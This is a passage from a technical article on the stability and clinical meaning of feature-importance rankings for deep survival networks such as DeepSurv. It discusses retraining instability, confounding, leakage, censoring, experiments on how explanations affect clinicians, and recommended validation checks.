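where dⱼ is the number of places feature j moves and n is the number of features. Suppose the features in places 1 to 5 swap with those in places 6 to 10. The two top-five lists then have nothing in common, but with 47 features the correlation is still 0.986. Reversing the order of the bottom 30 features, which may all have almost no effect, lowers it to 0.48 without changing the top 17. With 14 features, the first change would give 0.45, so the measure hides less in a short list.

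Balfaqih and Arief found correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 between different models' average rankings, but a mean top-five overlap of only 0.44. Rankings can therefore correlate strongly even when their top features differ. This makes it hard to judge the result in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026), where SHAP rankings from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.909 for a neural network and 0.990 for a random forest.

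Results on medical data are mixed. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) changed the seed or the order of the training data for neural networks for healthcare with identical architectures, and the explanations were about 33% consistent on average. In *Stabilizing Machine Learning for Reproducible and Explainable Results*, Vos, van Eijk and colleagues (2024) trained random forests on 683 breast tumour samples with two seeds. Cell size ranked first both times, but the next four features changed order. A different feature ranked first when they split the data in other ways.

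Rankings are more stable when features differ widely in importance. *Negative-Control Calibration and E-Value Bounding of Cancer-Survivor Mortality Contrasts* reports a Spearman correlation of 0.999 between SHAP rankings across 30 bootstrap resamples. For cardiovascular death, age had a mean absolute SHAP value of 1.159 and the next feature had 0.318, so it would take a lot of noise to reverse their order.

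### Few studies have retrained survival networks

There is little direct evidence on deep survival models. One exception is *A Deep Survival EWAS approach estimating risk profile*, which compares the stability of importance weights across ten data splits for several survival networks and Cox models. The models predict the time to a breast cancer diagnosis from chemical marks on DNA. These marks far outnumber the clinical features in a typical hospital model, so the results may not apply to such models.

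*Investigating Trustworthiness of Nonparametric Deep Survival Models for Alzheimer's Disease Progression Analysis* (2026) shuffles each feature ten times and averages the resulting loss of accuracy, but uses only the best saved version of each network. The averaging reduces noise from shuffling but doesn't show how retraining would affect the rankings. The radiotherapy study trained 50 networks, but its SHAP ranking pools all of them, so it doesn't show how much they differed.

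Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of survival prediction model for gastric adenocarcinoma patients*, trained DeepSurv and a random survival forest on 9,923 stomach cancer patients from SEER, a US cancer registry. On 4,254 test patients, the C-index was 0.770 for DeepSurv and 0.766 for the forest. The researchers ranked features by how much shuffling each one reduced accuracy, and the order differed between the two models. The forest's top five were overall cancer stage, positive lymph nodes, surgery, lymph nodes examined and chemotherapy.

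Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the structures of the two models. Overlapping features are another plausible cause. The 23 inputs include the overall stage and the T, N and M stages that doctors use to determine it, so one model can rely on the overall stage while another uses its components. The overlap is evident in the study's Cox results, where liver metastases had a hazard ratio of 3.29 on their own but 0.95 once the model also included the stages and other features.

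The "positive nodes" feature overlaps with the surgery feature in a less obvious way. In the training data, patients averaged 28 positive nodes but only 14 examined nodes, which is impossible for real counts. SEER records positive nodes as 98 for patients who had no nodes examined, and the study seems to have kept such codes as numbers, so the feature also shows whether a patient had nodes removed.

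Zeng and colleagues would have to train each model several times to show that architecture caused the disagreement. If two DeepSurv networks trained with different seeds disagreed as much as DeepSurv and the forest did, the change of seed alone could explain the disagreement.

### A theorem about interchangeable features

Caraker and colleagues proved that if two good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, no feature ranking can have all three of the following properties.

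- Faithful: if a model gives haemoglobin a larger attribution than haematocrit, the ranking for that model puts haemoglobin higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Complete: the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients, which concerns the sum of the attributions.)

Haemoglobin has the larger attribution in network A, and haematocrit has the larger attribution in network B. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say haemoglobin. If the ranking is stable, it must also put haemoglobin first for B. But a ranking that is faithful to B must put haematocrit first, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to both networks.

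The theorem assumes that good models can rank features in opposite orders, so its practical importance depends on how often they do. Caraker and colleagues derive this premise from symmetry. Suppose haemoglobin and haematocrit are fully interchangeable, meaning that swapping their columns would leave the distribution of the data, including the outcomes, unchanged. Then swapping the two inputs of any network that relies more on haemoglobin produces a network that has the same expected accuracy but relies more on haematocrit. If training treats the two inputs alike, each order is equally likely, so any fixed order is wrong for half the networks.

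Real features are rarely fully interchangeable. Write Δ for the average gap between two features' attributions across retrained models, and σ for the standard deviation of that gap. If the gaps are roughly normal, the share of models with the less common order is about

Φ(−Δ/σ).

With an average gap (Δ) of 0.05 and a standard deviation (σ) of 0.10, the formula predicts a rate of 31%. On 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets, it worked well when Δ/σ was at least 0.5. Below 0.5, it predicted an average rate of 40%, but the observed rate was 18%.

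Highly correlated features can still keep a stable order in the rankings. In the breast tumour data, mean area and the mean number of concave points had a correlation of 0.82 but changed order in only 2% of comparisons, because one mattered clearly more than the other. The largest perimeter and largest area, which had a correlation of 0.98, changed order in 48%.

### The proof and the measurements

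Caraker and colleagues checked the core theorem in the proof-checking language Lean. The theorem assumes only that some models rank features in opposite orders. Their results on how strongly boosted trees favour one of two correlated features need further assumptions about how the trees choose features. The proof doesn't establish how often opposite rankings occur in practice, which has to be measured.

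One survey covered 77 public datasets, with 20 boosted-tree models trained on each. In 71 datasets, at least one pair of features had a correlation above 0.5, and in 52 (68% of the 77), at least one such pair was unstable. That share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest. Six of the nine datasets in the survey's healthcare group had an unstable pair, although one of the nine is about software defects.

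The 68% is the share of datasets with at least one unstable pair, which may involve two unimportant features, so it doesn't show how often the top feature is unreliable. Caraker and colleagues call it a lower bound because a test with 20 models often misses a pair whose true flip rate is just above 10%. But such a test also produces false alarms. They calculate that a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of exceeding the 10% threshold. If a dataset had 30 such pairs and they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 90%.

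Their neural-network results are more relevant to deep survival models, though these networks classified tumours rather than predicting survival. Across 20 networks, 380 of the 435 feature pairs were unstable, compared with 162 for boosted trees. They explained a single network 20 times to find out how much of this instability came from SHAP's random sampling.

| What changed between runs | Unstable pairs | Average flip rate |
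| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP's sample of 50 reference cases | 47 of 435 | 3% |
| SHAP's sample of 200 reference cases | 18 of 435 | 2% |
| The trained network | 380 of 435 | 28% |

Sampling noise therefore explains only a small part of the instability, and interchangeable features can't explain all of it. In about 301 of the 435 pairs, both features belong to the same correlated group under Caraker and colleagues' grouping, so at least 79 of the unstable pairs combined features from different groups. The dataset has only 569 cases, which may have been too few for the networks to settle on one solution.

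### Does a hospital need a stable ranking?

An easy way to avoid the theorem's restriction is to allow ties. In the blood test example, "Anaemia ranks first and age second" can be faithful and stable for all four networks. The theorem only rules out a ranking that also specifies which blood test comes first, and many clinical purposes don't require that detail.

A hospital that uses one fixed network may not need stability under retraining either. Caraker and colleagues accept that a fixed procedure with a fixed seed gives a reproducible ranking. If the hospital runs network B and the haematocrit analyser starts giving wrong values, B's predictions will worsen far more than A's would have. The hospital should look at B's ranking, and it doesn't matter that another seed would have produced A.

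Unstable rankings become a problem when the hospital retrains the network on new patients, or when researchers present the ranking as a finding about the disease. If a paper reports that "haematocrit is the strongest predictor" based on network B, another team could fail to reproduce that result even with the same data and code.

### Grouping correlated features

An analyst can add up each patient's signed contributions for haemoglobin and haematocrit, just as for the columns of a one-hot coded category. The sum has a standard deviation of about 0.6 in all four networks, against 0.4 for age, so anaemia ranks first in each. Adding absolute values instead would double the apparent effect of anaemia in network D, because D's two coefficients largely cancel. For slopes, the sum gives the effect of both tests rising by one standard deviation together, which is a realistic change.

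Grouping does not show which test the network uses, so it would hide B's dependence on the haematocrit analyser. It also requires a rule for forming groups. Caraker and colleagues start from pairs with a correlation above 0.5, but a different threshold can produce different groups, and pairwise correlations can miss a feature that is a sum of several others.

### Reporting a range of ranks

Researchers can also retrain the network many times and report how each feature's rank varies. *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission* retrains its model on 100 bootstrap samples and records how often each feature enters the top ten. *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery* fits 50 models to different parts of the data and reports the mean and standard deviation of each feature's rank, along with how often the feature enters the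 top five.

A mean rank can hide how much a feature's rank varies between retrained networks. If half the networks resemble A and half resemble B, haemoglobin, haematocrit and age all have a mean rank of 2, but age is second in every network, while each blood test is first in half of them and third in the rest. An interval for each feature's rank would show this difference in variation, but it wouldn't show that one blood test is third whenever the other is first.

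*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) describes a stricter option of reporting only the feature orderings that hold across all good models. This gives up a full ranking, and the result depends on how much extra error the analyst accepts in a good model. The set of good models also changes with the training sample. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) found that existing importance measures for such sets were unstable, so it combines the set with bootstrapping.

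### Averaging over retrained networks

Caraker and colleagues recommend computing each feature's mean absolute SHAP value in every retrained model and averaging the results. In their simulations with boosted trees, single models changed the order of correlated features in 16% to 19% of comparisons. Averaging over 25 models reduced this rate to 3% to 4%. Bootstrapping the explanations of a single model made no difference.

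The number of models needed for a 5% flip rate is about

2.71 · σ²/Δ²,

or 11 models for the earlier gap of 0.05 and standard deviation of 0.10. For the largest perimeter and area in the tumour data, it is about 120. Caraker and colleagues report that the flip rate for this pair fell from 30% with 25 models to zero with 50. But they had only 50 models, so every average of 50 apparently used the same ones and could not disagree. Their own formula predicts a flip rate of about 14% for new sets of 50.

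Averaging may also produce a ranking that matches none of the individual networks. Age ranks second in both A and B, but averaging their attributions gives 0.3 for each blood test and 0.4 for age, which puts age first. A hospital that runs B would then have a stable ranking that is wrong for its network.

The hospital could avoid this by predicting with the average of the networks' log-risk scores. Breiman suggested combining models for this reason. The average of A and B is network C, and age does rank first in C. For exact gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP values with the same reference patients, the attributions for the combined score are the averages of the networks' signed attributions. The analyst must average these signed attributions before taking absolute values. Averaging D with its mirror image also gives C, where age ranks first, but averaging their absolute attributions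 gives each blood test 0.6 and ranks both above age.

Combining networks means training and maintaining perhaps 25 of them, and the hospital has to validate the combined model as a new one. Vos and colleagues instead take a vote across up to 400 retrained models to find the most important features for each patient. They count only the models that predicted the patient's outcome correctly, so the vote leaves out the features behind wrong predictions, and those may be the features a hospital most wants to know about.

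## What a ranking tells a clinician about patients

A feature ranking that matches what the network computes and stays the same after retraining shows which features the network relies on. Clinicians usually want to know why patients die and what would help them, and even such a ranking can be misleading about both.

### Planned dose and the doctor's judgement

In the bone-metastasis study, patients with a higher planned radiation dose had a lower predicted risk. *Explainable Deep Learning Model for Predicting Overall Survival* attributes this mainly to confounding by indication. Doctors choose a treatment partly by how ill the patient is, so treatment and survival can be associated even if the treatment has no effect on survival. They tend to plan longer courses for patients they expect to live longer, and a single session for patients with little time left.

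For example, suppose 100 patients have identical recorded features and the dose has no effect on survival. The doctor knows things that are not in the data, such as blood results, and judges that 60 of the patients have a better outlook.

| Doctor's judgement | Long course | Short course | One-year mortality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better outlook | 50 patients, 20 die | 10 patients, 4 die | 40% |
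| Worse outlook | 10 patients, 8 die | 30 patients, 24 die | 80% |
| All patients | 60 patients, 28 die (47%) | 40 patients, 28 die (70%) | 56% |

A network that receives the dose but not the doctor's judgement should predict a 47% risk of death for a long course and 70% for a short one. No better prediction is possible from its inputs, and an explanation that attributes the 23-point difference to dose is faithful to the network. But if the hospital gave all 100 patients the long course, 56 would still die. The network would predict only 47 deaths, which is too low because a long course would no longer indicate that the doctor expected the patient to live. Acting on the ranking would help no patients and make the predictions worse.

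In the study's Cox model, which adjusted for 12 other recorded features, a higher dose was still associated with longer survival. The researchers suggest that laboratory values and planned drug treatment, which were not measured, may explain the association. They cite randomised trials in which one session of 8 Gy and ten sessions totalling 30 Gy had similar palliative outcomes, but similar symptom relief does not imply similar survival. They conclude that only randomised comparisons could show whether a higher dose prolongs survival.

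Confounding by indication can also make a treatment look harmful. In the prostate cancer data, men who had radiotherapy progressed sooner than men who did not, and half of the radiotherapy group had progressed by about 48 months. Ofori-Minta and colleagues think this is because doctors gave radiotherapy to men with more advanced disease. *Development and Validation of a Mixture-of-Experts–Based Model for Postoperative In-Hospital Mortality* gives a similar warning about integrated gradients. A drug that raises blood pressure may receive a high attribution because doctors give it to unstable patients, so a high attribution is not a reason to withhold the drug.

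### Causes that act through other features

A ranking can also understate a real cause. Suppose a network has learned the log-risk score

g(x) = 0.8 · (performance status) + 0.1 · (liver metastases),

with both features standardised. Suppose also that liver metastases make patients frailer, so that an increase of one standard deviation in liver metastases worsens performance status by 0.5 standard deviations. The total effect of liver metastases on the score is then 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. The ranking uses only the 0.1, which is the part that does not pass through performance status.

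The 0.1 correctly describes how the network uses liver metastases, but a clinician who concludes from it that they hardly matter is off by a factor of five. If the hospital had never recorded performance status, a retrained network would give liver metastases a coefficient closer to 0.5 and rank them higher, even though the disease was the same. This dependence on the other features in the model may also partly explain why the hazard ratio for liver metastases fell so far in the stomach cancer study by Zeng and colleagues once the model included cancer stage and other features.

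### When use of care stands in for health

Some features describe a patient's contact with the health system. In *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*, a study of Ontario, Canada, a boosted-tree model ranked age first, the number of outpatient hospital visits second, the number of contacts with the health system fourth and breast cancer screening eighth.

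Outpatient visits mostly reflect illness, but they also depend on whether a person lives near a clinic and can take time off work. If the model associates more visits with higher risk, it predicts a lower risk for someone who struggles to see a doctor than for an equally ill person who doesn't. A health service that used these predictions to decide who gets extra care could then pass over people who already receive too little. Screening records are also ambiguous, because women who attend are often well enough to go and have a doctor who reminds them. A screening record can therefore indicate good health whether or not screening prevents deaths.

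The prostate network relied on where a patient received care. The code for the centre that supplied the tumour sample ranked twelfth, with a mean absolute gradient of 0.105, ahead of most of the 27 genes. The code could reflect differences in patients, treatment or length of follow-up, and the ranking can't show which.

### Features recorded after the prediction

Leakage occurs when the features contain information that is unavailable at the time of prediction. In *A deep-learning approach to predict mortality in very-low-birth-weight infants*, Bozhbanbayeva, Abilbayeva and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSurv on infants weighing at most 1,500 grams at birth. Their data came from 958 infants in intensive care in Kazakhstan, 244 of whom died. Follow-up began at birth. Among the high contributors in the SHAP analysis was disseminated intravascular coagulation, a disorder in which clots form throughout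 the body and use up what the blood needs to clot. This disorder can develop at any point during the stay, and the data record only whether an infant was diagnosed with it, not when. The same is true of bleeding in the brain, a severe bowel disease and respiratory distress syndrome.

Suppose that 20 of 100 infants develop the clotting disorder, and 16 of those 20 die. Of the other 80 infants, 9 die. A network trained on these records learns to predict a risk of death of 80% with the disorder and 11% without it. On admission, only 3 of the 100 infants have the disorder, and 2 of them die. The doctor enters "no" for the other 97, and the network predicts a risk of 11% for each, but 23 of them (24%) die. The prediction is too low because 17 of the 97 develop the disorder later, whereas "no" in the training data meant that the infant never developed it.

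Testing on held-out infants would not expose this error, because their records contain the same later diagnoses. DeepSurv's C-index of 0.86 on the test infants, against 0.76 for a Cox model, may therefore partly reflect information that no doctor has at birth. Bozhbanbayeva and colleagues acknowledge that the disorder's high contribution doesn't show how predictive it is at the start. They advise users of their online calculator to enter new diagnoses as they arise. This corrects the input once an infant has the disorder, but until then, entering "no" still makes the predicted risk too low.

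The bone-metastasis study avoided a similar leak by using the planned radiation dose instead of the administered dose. A patient who dies partway through a course receives less radiation than planned, so the administered dose contains information about survival. The researchers tried the administered dose only as a check, and it differed from the planned dose in 19 of 472 patients. The average C-index was 0.793 with the administered dose and 0.781 with the planned dose. Leakage would cause a difference in this direction, but the difference is small compared with the variation between test sets.

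Leakage probably affects the top of the prostate ranking. The network predicts progression from the start of treatment, yet its second-ranked feature is a new tumour after initial treatment, which is nearly the outcome itself. The top feature, cancer status, may also date from follow-up. The data were missing 12% of the values for new tumours and 17% of those for cancer status. Before setting aside the test patients, Ofori-Minta and colleagues filled these gaps using each man's progression status and time, the outcome the network predicts.

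### When some patients disappear early

Censoring can make a network rely on a feature that has no effect on survival. Suppose patients at hospitals X and Y die at the same rate. Hospital X records every death. At hospital Y, half the patients who are about to die move to a hospice, and Y loses contact with them. These patients leave the data at about the time they would have died, so the number still at risk is the same as at X, but the recorded hazard is half as large. A network that receives the hospital as a feature learns a log-risk of −0.69 for Y relative to X. The feature would rank high, and a clinician might conclude that Y provides better care.

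If leaving the study depends only on features the network receives, the partial likelihood can account for it, as long as the network can represent the true hazard. DeepSurv can't represent the true hazard if a feature's effect changes over time. It then learns an average effect that depends on how long patients stay under observation, so losing some groups early can change both the size and the sign of the learned effect.

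The neonatal study censored infants on the day they were transferred out of intensive care. By day 25, only 89 of the 286 test infants were still under observation and at most 83 had died, so at least 114 had left alive. Infants often leave intensive care because they are doing well, so those who stay would be sicker. If healthy heavier infants leave sooner, the heavier infants who remain are disproportionately ill, and the network will underestimate how much a higher birth weight protects against death. Bozhbanbayeva and colleagues acknowledge that censoring may have been related to the infants' risk of death.

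The bone-metastasis study lost contact with 96 of its 472 patients within the year, half of them within 17.5 days. One-year mortality was therefore between 51%, if all 96 survived the year, and 72%, if they all died. The researchers repeated the analysis without these patients and found a similar C-index, 0.773. This shows that the model predicts well for patients with known outcomes, but not whether the missing patients had the same prospects. If dying patients on short courses were the most likely to lose contact, the network would have underestimated the association between a higher dose and survival.

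### Checking a ranking against medical knowledge

The best reason to compare a ranking with medical knowledge is to find mistakes, though researchers often do it to support the ranking. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery, credits explanations with helping clinicians discuss individual cases and detect implausible model behaviour. A cancer specialist who saw "new tumour after initial treatment" near the top of the prostate ranking could have asked when doctors recorded it, and would have found a problem that the C-index of 0.84 did not reveal.

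A sensible ranking is much weaker evidence than a strange one, because researchers mostly choose features they already expect to matter. Suppose a specialist would accept 12 of the 14 features in the bone-metastasis study as important. The top five features in a random ranking would then all be acceptable 40% of the time. If the specialist would accept 13, the figure is 64%.

Checking whether each feature raises or lowers the risk is a stricter test, since random signs would be right for all five features only once in 32 tries. But bad explanations are rarely random, and they can still get the signs right. In the earlier SurvLIME example with a missing intercept, both signs were correct but the order was wrong.

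Leaked features, whose values aren't known until after the prediction is needed, are especially likely to look medically plausible, because complications that precede death really are dangerous. *Interpretable machine learning–based prediction of 90-day mortality after endovascular treatment* reports that pneumonia that developed after a stroke was by far the most important feature in a random forest, and describes the effects of this and other top features as consistent with clinical understanding. They are, but a doctor who wants a prediction straight after the procedure can't yet know who will get pneumonia. A clinician therefore needs to check whether the value would have been available at that point, which medical knowledge about pneumonia doesn't show.

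Researchers can also easily find a justification for a ranking after seeing it. The gene MYH6, known for its role in heart muscle, ranked sixth in the prostate network. Ofori-Minta and colleagues support its importance by citing a 2024 paper reporting that it suppresses prostate tumours. But they had chosen all 27 genes partly for their interactions with genes already linked to prostate cancer, so they could probably have found a supporting paper for several of the others. To test a ranking against prior knowledge, researchers need to state which genes they expect to rank highly before they see the results.

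Some clinicians judge an explanation mainly by whether they agree with it. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, many cardiovascular clinicians liked SHAP charts because the charts fitted their experience. One said of the top feature, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." Another did not know what a SHAP value was. Clinicians who accept only the rankings they expected can't learn anything new about patients from them.

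### What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

Even if a ranking doesn't identify causes, explanations might help clinicians decide when to believe a prediction. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For some patients they also saw a model's predictions, and 226 randomly chosen clinicians saw heat maps of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

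Some of the models in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (University of Michigan) were deliberately biased. One relied on low bone density in patients over 80, and its heat maps highlighted the bones. If explanations help people to catch a bad model, heat maps like these should have done so.

In a later experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a model's prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad explanation added. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts the experiment among only eight studies with a low risk of bias.

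| Experiment | Accuracy without AI | Change with AI | Change with AI and explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respiratory failure, standard model | 73.0% | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Respiratory failure, biased model | 73.0% | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |
| Brain scans | 82.5% | +5.2 points | +6.0 points |

The explanation added between 0.8 and 2.2 points in all three rows. The gains with the biased model and on the brain scans were not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons also saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice could account for part of their improvement.

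*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen tested whether explanations changed performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. These counts don't reflect the size of each effect, and only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

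Clinicians' opinions of explanations are a poor guide to how those explanations affect their decisions. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs. An AI's suggestion changed their prescriptions, but showing the importance of each feature did not increase the suggestion's influence. How useful a doctor found the explanations was unrelated to whether the explanations had affected the doses. An explanation's format can also matter more than its content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) found that members of the public and medical students preferred one explanation method to SHAP, apparently because they preferred text to charts.

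In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians explanations of a deep network's predictions of death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. For each of five synthetic patients, the participants listed the five features they considered most important, and could change the list after each explanation. Integrated gradients, a gradient method, affected their trust, understanding and lists more than rules or counterfactuals (changes to the patient's data that would lower the predicted risk) did.

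This shows that attributions influence clinicians, but not that they improve decisions. The network rated all five patients as high-risk, and an expert had confirmed that they looked high-risk, so the participants had no chance to reject a bad prediction. There was also no correct list to compare theirs with. Seeing the attributions changed what clinicians considered important, so their later agreement with a ranking would not independently support it.

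### An experiment with survival predictions

In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) showed oncologists survival predictions without explanations. The 51 US oncologists estimated the life expectancy of three fictional patients with advanced lung cancer, then saw an algorithm's estimate and answered again. The researchers counted an answer as accurate if it was within a third of a reference value from an established prognostic index that they had updated.

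Accuracy rose from 54.9% to 75.8%. Almost all of the gain came from estimates in months. When the algorithm only described a patient's prognosis as good, intermediate or poor compared with the doctor's other patients, accuracy rose by just 2.0 points. Recommendations changed by only 0.7 points for palliative care and 1.3 points for conversations about future care. Doctors already recommended these in 70% and 82% of cases, which left limited room for an increase.

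The algorithm was hypothetical and its estimates in months were centred on the reference values, so the gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. For a patient with a reference life expectancy of 21 months, doctors saw "18 to 24 months". The experiment therefore shows that oncologists adopt a number they are given, but it does not show that they can tell a good survival prediction from a bad one. Parikh and colleagues suggest that explanations might affect decisions more and propose testing them next.

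Clinicians in these experiments were not shown LIME or gradient explanations of a predicted survival time or curve. The experiments also didn't test a feature ranking for a whole group of patients, so the evidence on how such rankings affect care is indirect.

### The dispute over explanations at the bedside

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that current explanation methods can't justify decisions about individual patients. A heat map shows which part of an image mattered, but not which feature there the model used or whether it was right to use it. Clinicians tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended that hospitals rely on thorough validation instead, and keep explanations for developers looking for faults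 in a model.

The same gap exists for survival predictions. A clinician can't tell from "Planned dose: −0.168" whether the network has learned a benefit of radiation or a doctor's opinion. One who believes in higher doses can easily read it as evidence of a benefit.

*Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* takes the view that doctors need to be able to question a prediction before they act on it, although it also warns that explanations can be unstable and don't describe causes. But questioning a prediction only helps if the answers are informative, and the explanations of Jabbour and colleagues' biased models did not help clinicians enough. According to Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, an explanation has to enable a clinician, patient or hospital to understand or do something specific.

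A better argument for bedside explanations is that validation measures average performance, and a well-validated model can still be wrong about an individual patient. Suppose someone types a creatinine of 11 mg/dL instead of 1.1. The predicted risk jumps, and an attribution that ranks creatinine far above every other feature points the doctor to the error. This works as long as the attribution is faithful to the network, whether or not high creatinine causes death. But a simple alert for extreme laboratory values would catch the same error, so a fair trial of bedside attributions would have to compare them with that alert as well as with the prediction alone.

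## Checks to make before clinicians rely on a ranking

An analyst can detect many of the faults described so far before showing anyone a ranking. The checks below are in the order to run them, because an early failure can make the later ones pointless. They assume the analyst has already removed features recorded after the time of prediction, since a leaked feature could pass every check.

### Comparing the network with a Cox model

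The analyst first fits a Cox model to the network's input features and tests both models on the same data splits. *Explainable Deep Learning Model for Predicting Overall Survival* includes this comparison for patients with bone metastases.

| Measure | DeepSurv | Cox model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C-index | 0.779 (0.751–0.807) | 0.763 (0.737–0.789) |
| Brier score, averaged over follow-up | 0.135 (0.122–0.149) | 0.142 (0.128–0.156) |
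| Observed deaths divided by predicted deaths, one year | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Calibration slope, one year | 1.02 | 0.90 |

One model can be better than the other even when their intervals overlap. Both models predicted the same patients, so a bootstrap sample of easy cases raises both C-indices. Studies should therefore report the difference between the C-indices, calculated within each bootstrap sample. If the two C-indices had a correlation of 0.9 across samples, the interval for the difference of 0.016 would be about 0.004 to 0.028, which favours DeepSurv. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be −0.011 to 0.043, which includes zero and so doesn't show which model is better. Even a difference of 0.028 means ordering only about 3 more patient pairs in every 100 correctly.

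The researchers conclude that a simple bedside score could replace the network without loss of accuracy. A Cox model also needs no LIME approximation, because its coefficients are the model itself, and refitting it to the same data gives the same coefficients. It is just as vulnerable to confounding, leakage and near-duplicate features, but it avoids errors from the explanation method and from randomness in training.

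The researchers also give two reasons not to dismiss networks. Their 472 patients were too few to rule out weak interactions, and a network may do better with richer inputs such as images or series of laboratory values. A Cox model can't use a scan until someone has turned it into measurements, so a network that uses scans should be compared with a Cox model that includes the measurements radiologists already make. A compromise is to use a network to reduce the scan to one number and enter that number into a Cox model, which keeps readable coefficients for all the clinical features.

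If the network does not clearly predict better than a Cox model with the same features, the analyst should report the Cox model's coefficients and use the network only to look for effects that the Cox model missed. If it does, the analyst can report the improvement, and the network's ranking is worth checking.

### Calibration and new patients

DeepSurv's ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 0.94, so it predicted about 6% more deaths than occurred. A calibration slope below 1 means predictions are too extreme, so the Cox model's high risks were somewhat too high and its low risks too low. The analyst should report the ratio and the slope at the time horizon clinicians will use, with a plot of predicted against observed risk.

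The analyst then repeats these calculations and recalculates the C-index on patients from another hospital, which the bone-metastasis study did not do. With 100 deaths among the new patients, the ratio of observed to predicted deaths has a margin of error of up to about 20%.

A network that passes can be reported to predict well for patients like those tested. If it fails, the ranking still describes the network and may help developers find the fault, but it shouldn't inform care.

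### Settings and repeated explanations

Before looking at any ranking, the analyst should fix and publish everything that can change it:

- the output and horizon
- the reference patient, or the kernel width and number of neighbours
- the scaling of the features
- the summary statistic and the rule for grouping features

Analysts should choose the explanation settings before seeing any rankings and publish them in the report. Otherwise they could easily try several settings and keep the most plausible ranking. A published setting can still be a poor choice, so the report should also show the ranking under a reasonable alternative, such as half the LIME kernel width. If two features swap places, the report can state their order only for the chosen setting.

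Next, the analyst reruns the explanation at least ten times with new random numbers, keeping the network and the patients fixed. The test by Goldwasser and Hooker gives the number of top ranks that are stable despite sampling noise. If only membership of the top five matters, a second version of the test compares those five features with the rest and ignores the order among the five.

If the ranking stays stable across reruns, sampling noise doesn't explain the order, but the method may still be biased. If the ranking changes, the analyst can sample more neighbours or average more runs. Integrated gradients with a fixed reference patient needs no reruns, but the analyst should double the number of integration steps and check that the order stays the same.

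### Retraining with a noise feature

The analyst then retrains the network about 100 times, each time with a new seed and a bootstrap sample of the training patients, and ranks the features for each network on a bootstrap sample of the test patients. The reference patient and the scaling stay the same. If training uses a validation set to decide when to stop, the analyst must separate those patients before resampling, or copies of the same patient could end up in both the training and validation sets.

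For each feature, the report gives the range of ranks that covers the middle 95% of the networks. For each pair of features, it gives the flip rate, which is the share of networks in which the two features appear in their less common order. With 100 networks, a flip rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, compared with about 13 points with 20 networks. The ranges may be slightly too wide, because each bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct patients.

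Caraker and colleagues recommend a quicker test with as few as five networks. It divides the average gap between two features by the gap's standard error, giving a number Z. They say that a Z of at least 1.96 means a flip rate of about 2.5% or less, but their own formula contradicts this. For M networks, it gives a flip rate of about

Φ(−Z/√M).

A Z of 1.96 therefore corresponds to a flip rate of 19% with five networks and 35% with 25 networks. The test can show that two features differ on average, but a hospital that retrains its network once needs to know the flip rate.

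Each retraining should also include a noise feature, made by shuffling a real column among the patients so that its values are realistic but carry no information about survival. Its mean absolute attribution will still be above zero because the network picks up chance patterns. A real feature passes if it outscores the noise feature, reshuffled for each network, in at least 95% of the networks. A useless feature would pass at most about one time in 20, so about 35 of 694 useless genes could still pass.

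The noise feature should have the same distribution as the feature it is compared with. For a rare mutation, this means a shuffled 0/1 column in which 1s are equally rare. If the feature passes, it is fair to report that the networks relied on it more than on noise. A feature with a weak real effect can also fail, so a failure shows only that the data don't distinguish the feature from noise.

### Planting a known effect

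Retraining can't show whether the explanation method finds the right features, because nobody knows which features are right for the real data. The analyst can create a dataset where the right features are known by keeping every patient's real features, including their correlations, and simulating only the outcomes.

The analyst chooses a log-risk function g*(x), for example one where creatinine matters, urea doesn't, and age matters only above 75. To simulate a time of death T, the analyst draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and finds the time at which the patient's survival probability equals U. With proportional hazards, this means solving

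H₀(T) = −log(U) / exp(g*(x)).

If the baseline hazard is 0.02 per month, g* is 0.69 and U is 0.5, then H₀(T) is 0.69/2, or about 0.35, and the simulated patient dies after about 17 months. The analyst also draws a censoring time that follows the pattern in the real data. If that time is 12 months, the record shows the patient alive at last contact at 12 months.

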